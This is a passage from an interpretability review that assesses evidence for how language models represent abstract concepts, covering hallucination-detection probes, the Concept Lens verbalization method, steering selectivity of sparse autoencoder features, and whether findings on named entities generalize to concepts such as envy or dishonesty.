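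It is also unclear whether a linear representation is adequate here. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, used the same kind of data with Qwen2.5-7B and reported an AUC of 0.95 for a probe with hidden layers, against 0.90 for a linear one. But when both probes wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine cases, their recall was almost equal, at 70% and 69%. Each probe's reported AUC is also identical to its accuracy to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error. The case for a non-linear representation is therefore weak.

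### Concepts that the text leaves unsaid

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, do without labelled spans.

 

Concept Lens is a method for finding the phrase that best describes a hidden state. The model generates candidate phrases, such as "black hole". Each candidate goes into a fixed prompt that contains an instruction to remember the concept, followed by an unrelated fact about Paris. The hidden states at that fact give a vector for the candidate, and the method ranks the candidates by how closely their vectors match the original state.

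Gong and colleagues tested this on 2,400 sentences that hint at an unstated phrase. One describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, so the model has to get from "black hole" to "event horizon". Across five models, the right phrase was among the top ten in 37% or 55% of cases, depending on which existing method supplied the first clues. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten in 80–99% of cases, so most failures occurred because the phrase was missing from the candidates. Replacing one concept's vector with another's also shifted the models' answers in the expected direction.

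Some of the examples involve much more abstract concepts. Given two versions of a puzzle, one of them contradictory, a model answered "Noor is the youngest" both times. The readout was "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory version and "youngest person" for the other. In paired conversations, "humour or irony" ranked much higher when a phrase was sarcastic than when it was sincere. A theory of abstract concepts needs this kind of evidence, because no particular word in the text corresponds to the label. But these examples were selected, and the large-scale tests used phrases more like "black hole", which behave much more like names.

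### Changing one concept without changing others

Abstract concepts overlap, so an experiment that changes one may change another. Envy, for example, tends to come with negative sentiment, and democracy with political news. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They used a program to generate 382,459 training sentences and assign each one a voice (active or passive), a tense (past or present), a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They therefore knew which concepts each sentence contained, and could control how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together.

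In Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, each concept's linear probe decoded that concept accurately but performed at chance on the others. Most sparse autoencoder features also predicted only one concept. However, each concept was spread over many features, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its full accuracy.

Mueller and colleagues then took the feature that correlated best with each value, set it to five times its highest normal activation, and used probes at the model's last layer to measure what changed. If Δ is the change in a value's log-odds, the steering selectivity of a feature is

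$$\text{steering selectivity} = \frac{|\Delta_{\text{target}}|}{\sum_j |\Delta_j|}$$

where the sum covers all the values of the other three concepts. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is a different measure.) The table gives the averages for three types of autoencoder when the two chosen values were almost uncorrelated in the training data. An SSAE learns from the differences between pairs of states.

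| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.37 |

At a selectivity of 0.25, the side effects total four times the intended effect. They are spread over seven to nine values, so each value changes about half as much as the target on average. A feature that predicts only sentiment can therefore still alter tense or domain when a researcher amplifies it.

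Steering two of the features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. Steering also had large side effects, so this additivity isn't enough to show that two mechanisms are independent, although researchers sometimes treat it as a sign that they are.

Five times the highest normal activation is an extreme change, and a single feature captures only part of a concept that is spread across ten. Smaller changes to several features might have had fewer side effects. The researchers also measured the effects with probes, not in generated text. Even so, they tested simple concepts in machine-made sentences with perfect labels, which should be close to the best case. The result also applies to entity categories. Experiments that erase "person" from a model rarely measure what happens to tense, sentiment or topic, so they can't show that the model's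 errors came from losing the category alone.

### What each claim needs

The table lists claims researchers might make about an abstract concept, the evidence each claim would need, and the closest evidence from the studies above.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states carry information about the concept | A probe that beats averaged word vectors and a random-weights model on text from a new source | 91% for ambition, but 87% from word vectors alone |
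| The model represents the concept apart from its typical words | The same words with different labels, and whole kinds of example left out of training | Sarcastic and sincere uses of the same phrase, in a few examples |
| The concept is most decodable at a certain depth | The same best layer for several ways of reading the text | At the word vectors, averaging gives 87% and the last token about 50% |
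| The concept has a linear form | A linear probe that matches a non-linear one with the same training | Unclear for fabricated names |
| The model uses the concept | A predicted change in output, larger than that from random changes of equal size | Swaps of phrases such as "black hole" |
| Researchers can change the concept alone | Measurements of other concepts after the change | Large side effects for voice, tense, sentiment and domain |
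| A finding about names holds for abstract concepts in general | Predictions from NER that succeed on many concepts with different spans, labels, words, contexts and negatives | None |

NER results can't fill in the last column for envy or dishonesty. Defenders of the task can reply that the results were never meant to, and that researchers can develop methods on names before applying them to harder cases. Past work supports this. The ambition study uses linear probes and small-probe controls that researchers developed on linguistic tasks, and Obeso's team got token-level detection to work by limiting it to entities. Mistakes are also easier to notice when the right answer is clear. For example, anyone who knows how control tasks work for parts of speech can easily see the flaw in the scrambled-label control.

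Critics can answer that names are so closely tied to words that success on them shows little about abstraction. Word vectors without context already achieved most of the score for entity typing on OntoNotes. This is a good reason to distrust general claims based on high NER scores, but a weaker reason to prefer the existing abstract datasets, because word vectors alone did nearly as well on ambition. NER even has an advantage, because ambiguous names such as "Washington" let a researcher change the category without changing the word. The ambition pairs keep the sentence structure the same but change the words, so they can't separate a concept from its vocabulary in the same way.

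The methods are therefore more likely to generalize than the measurements. A researcher studying dishonesty can reuse the baselines, held-out tests and interventions from work on names, but needs to measure the best layer, the number of directions and the size of an erasure effect again. It is also uncertain whether models represent dishonesty linearly.
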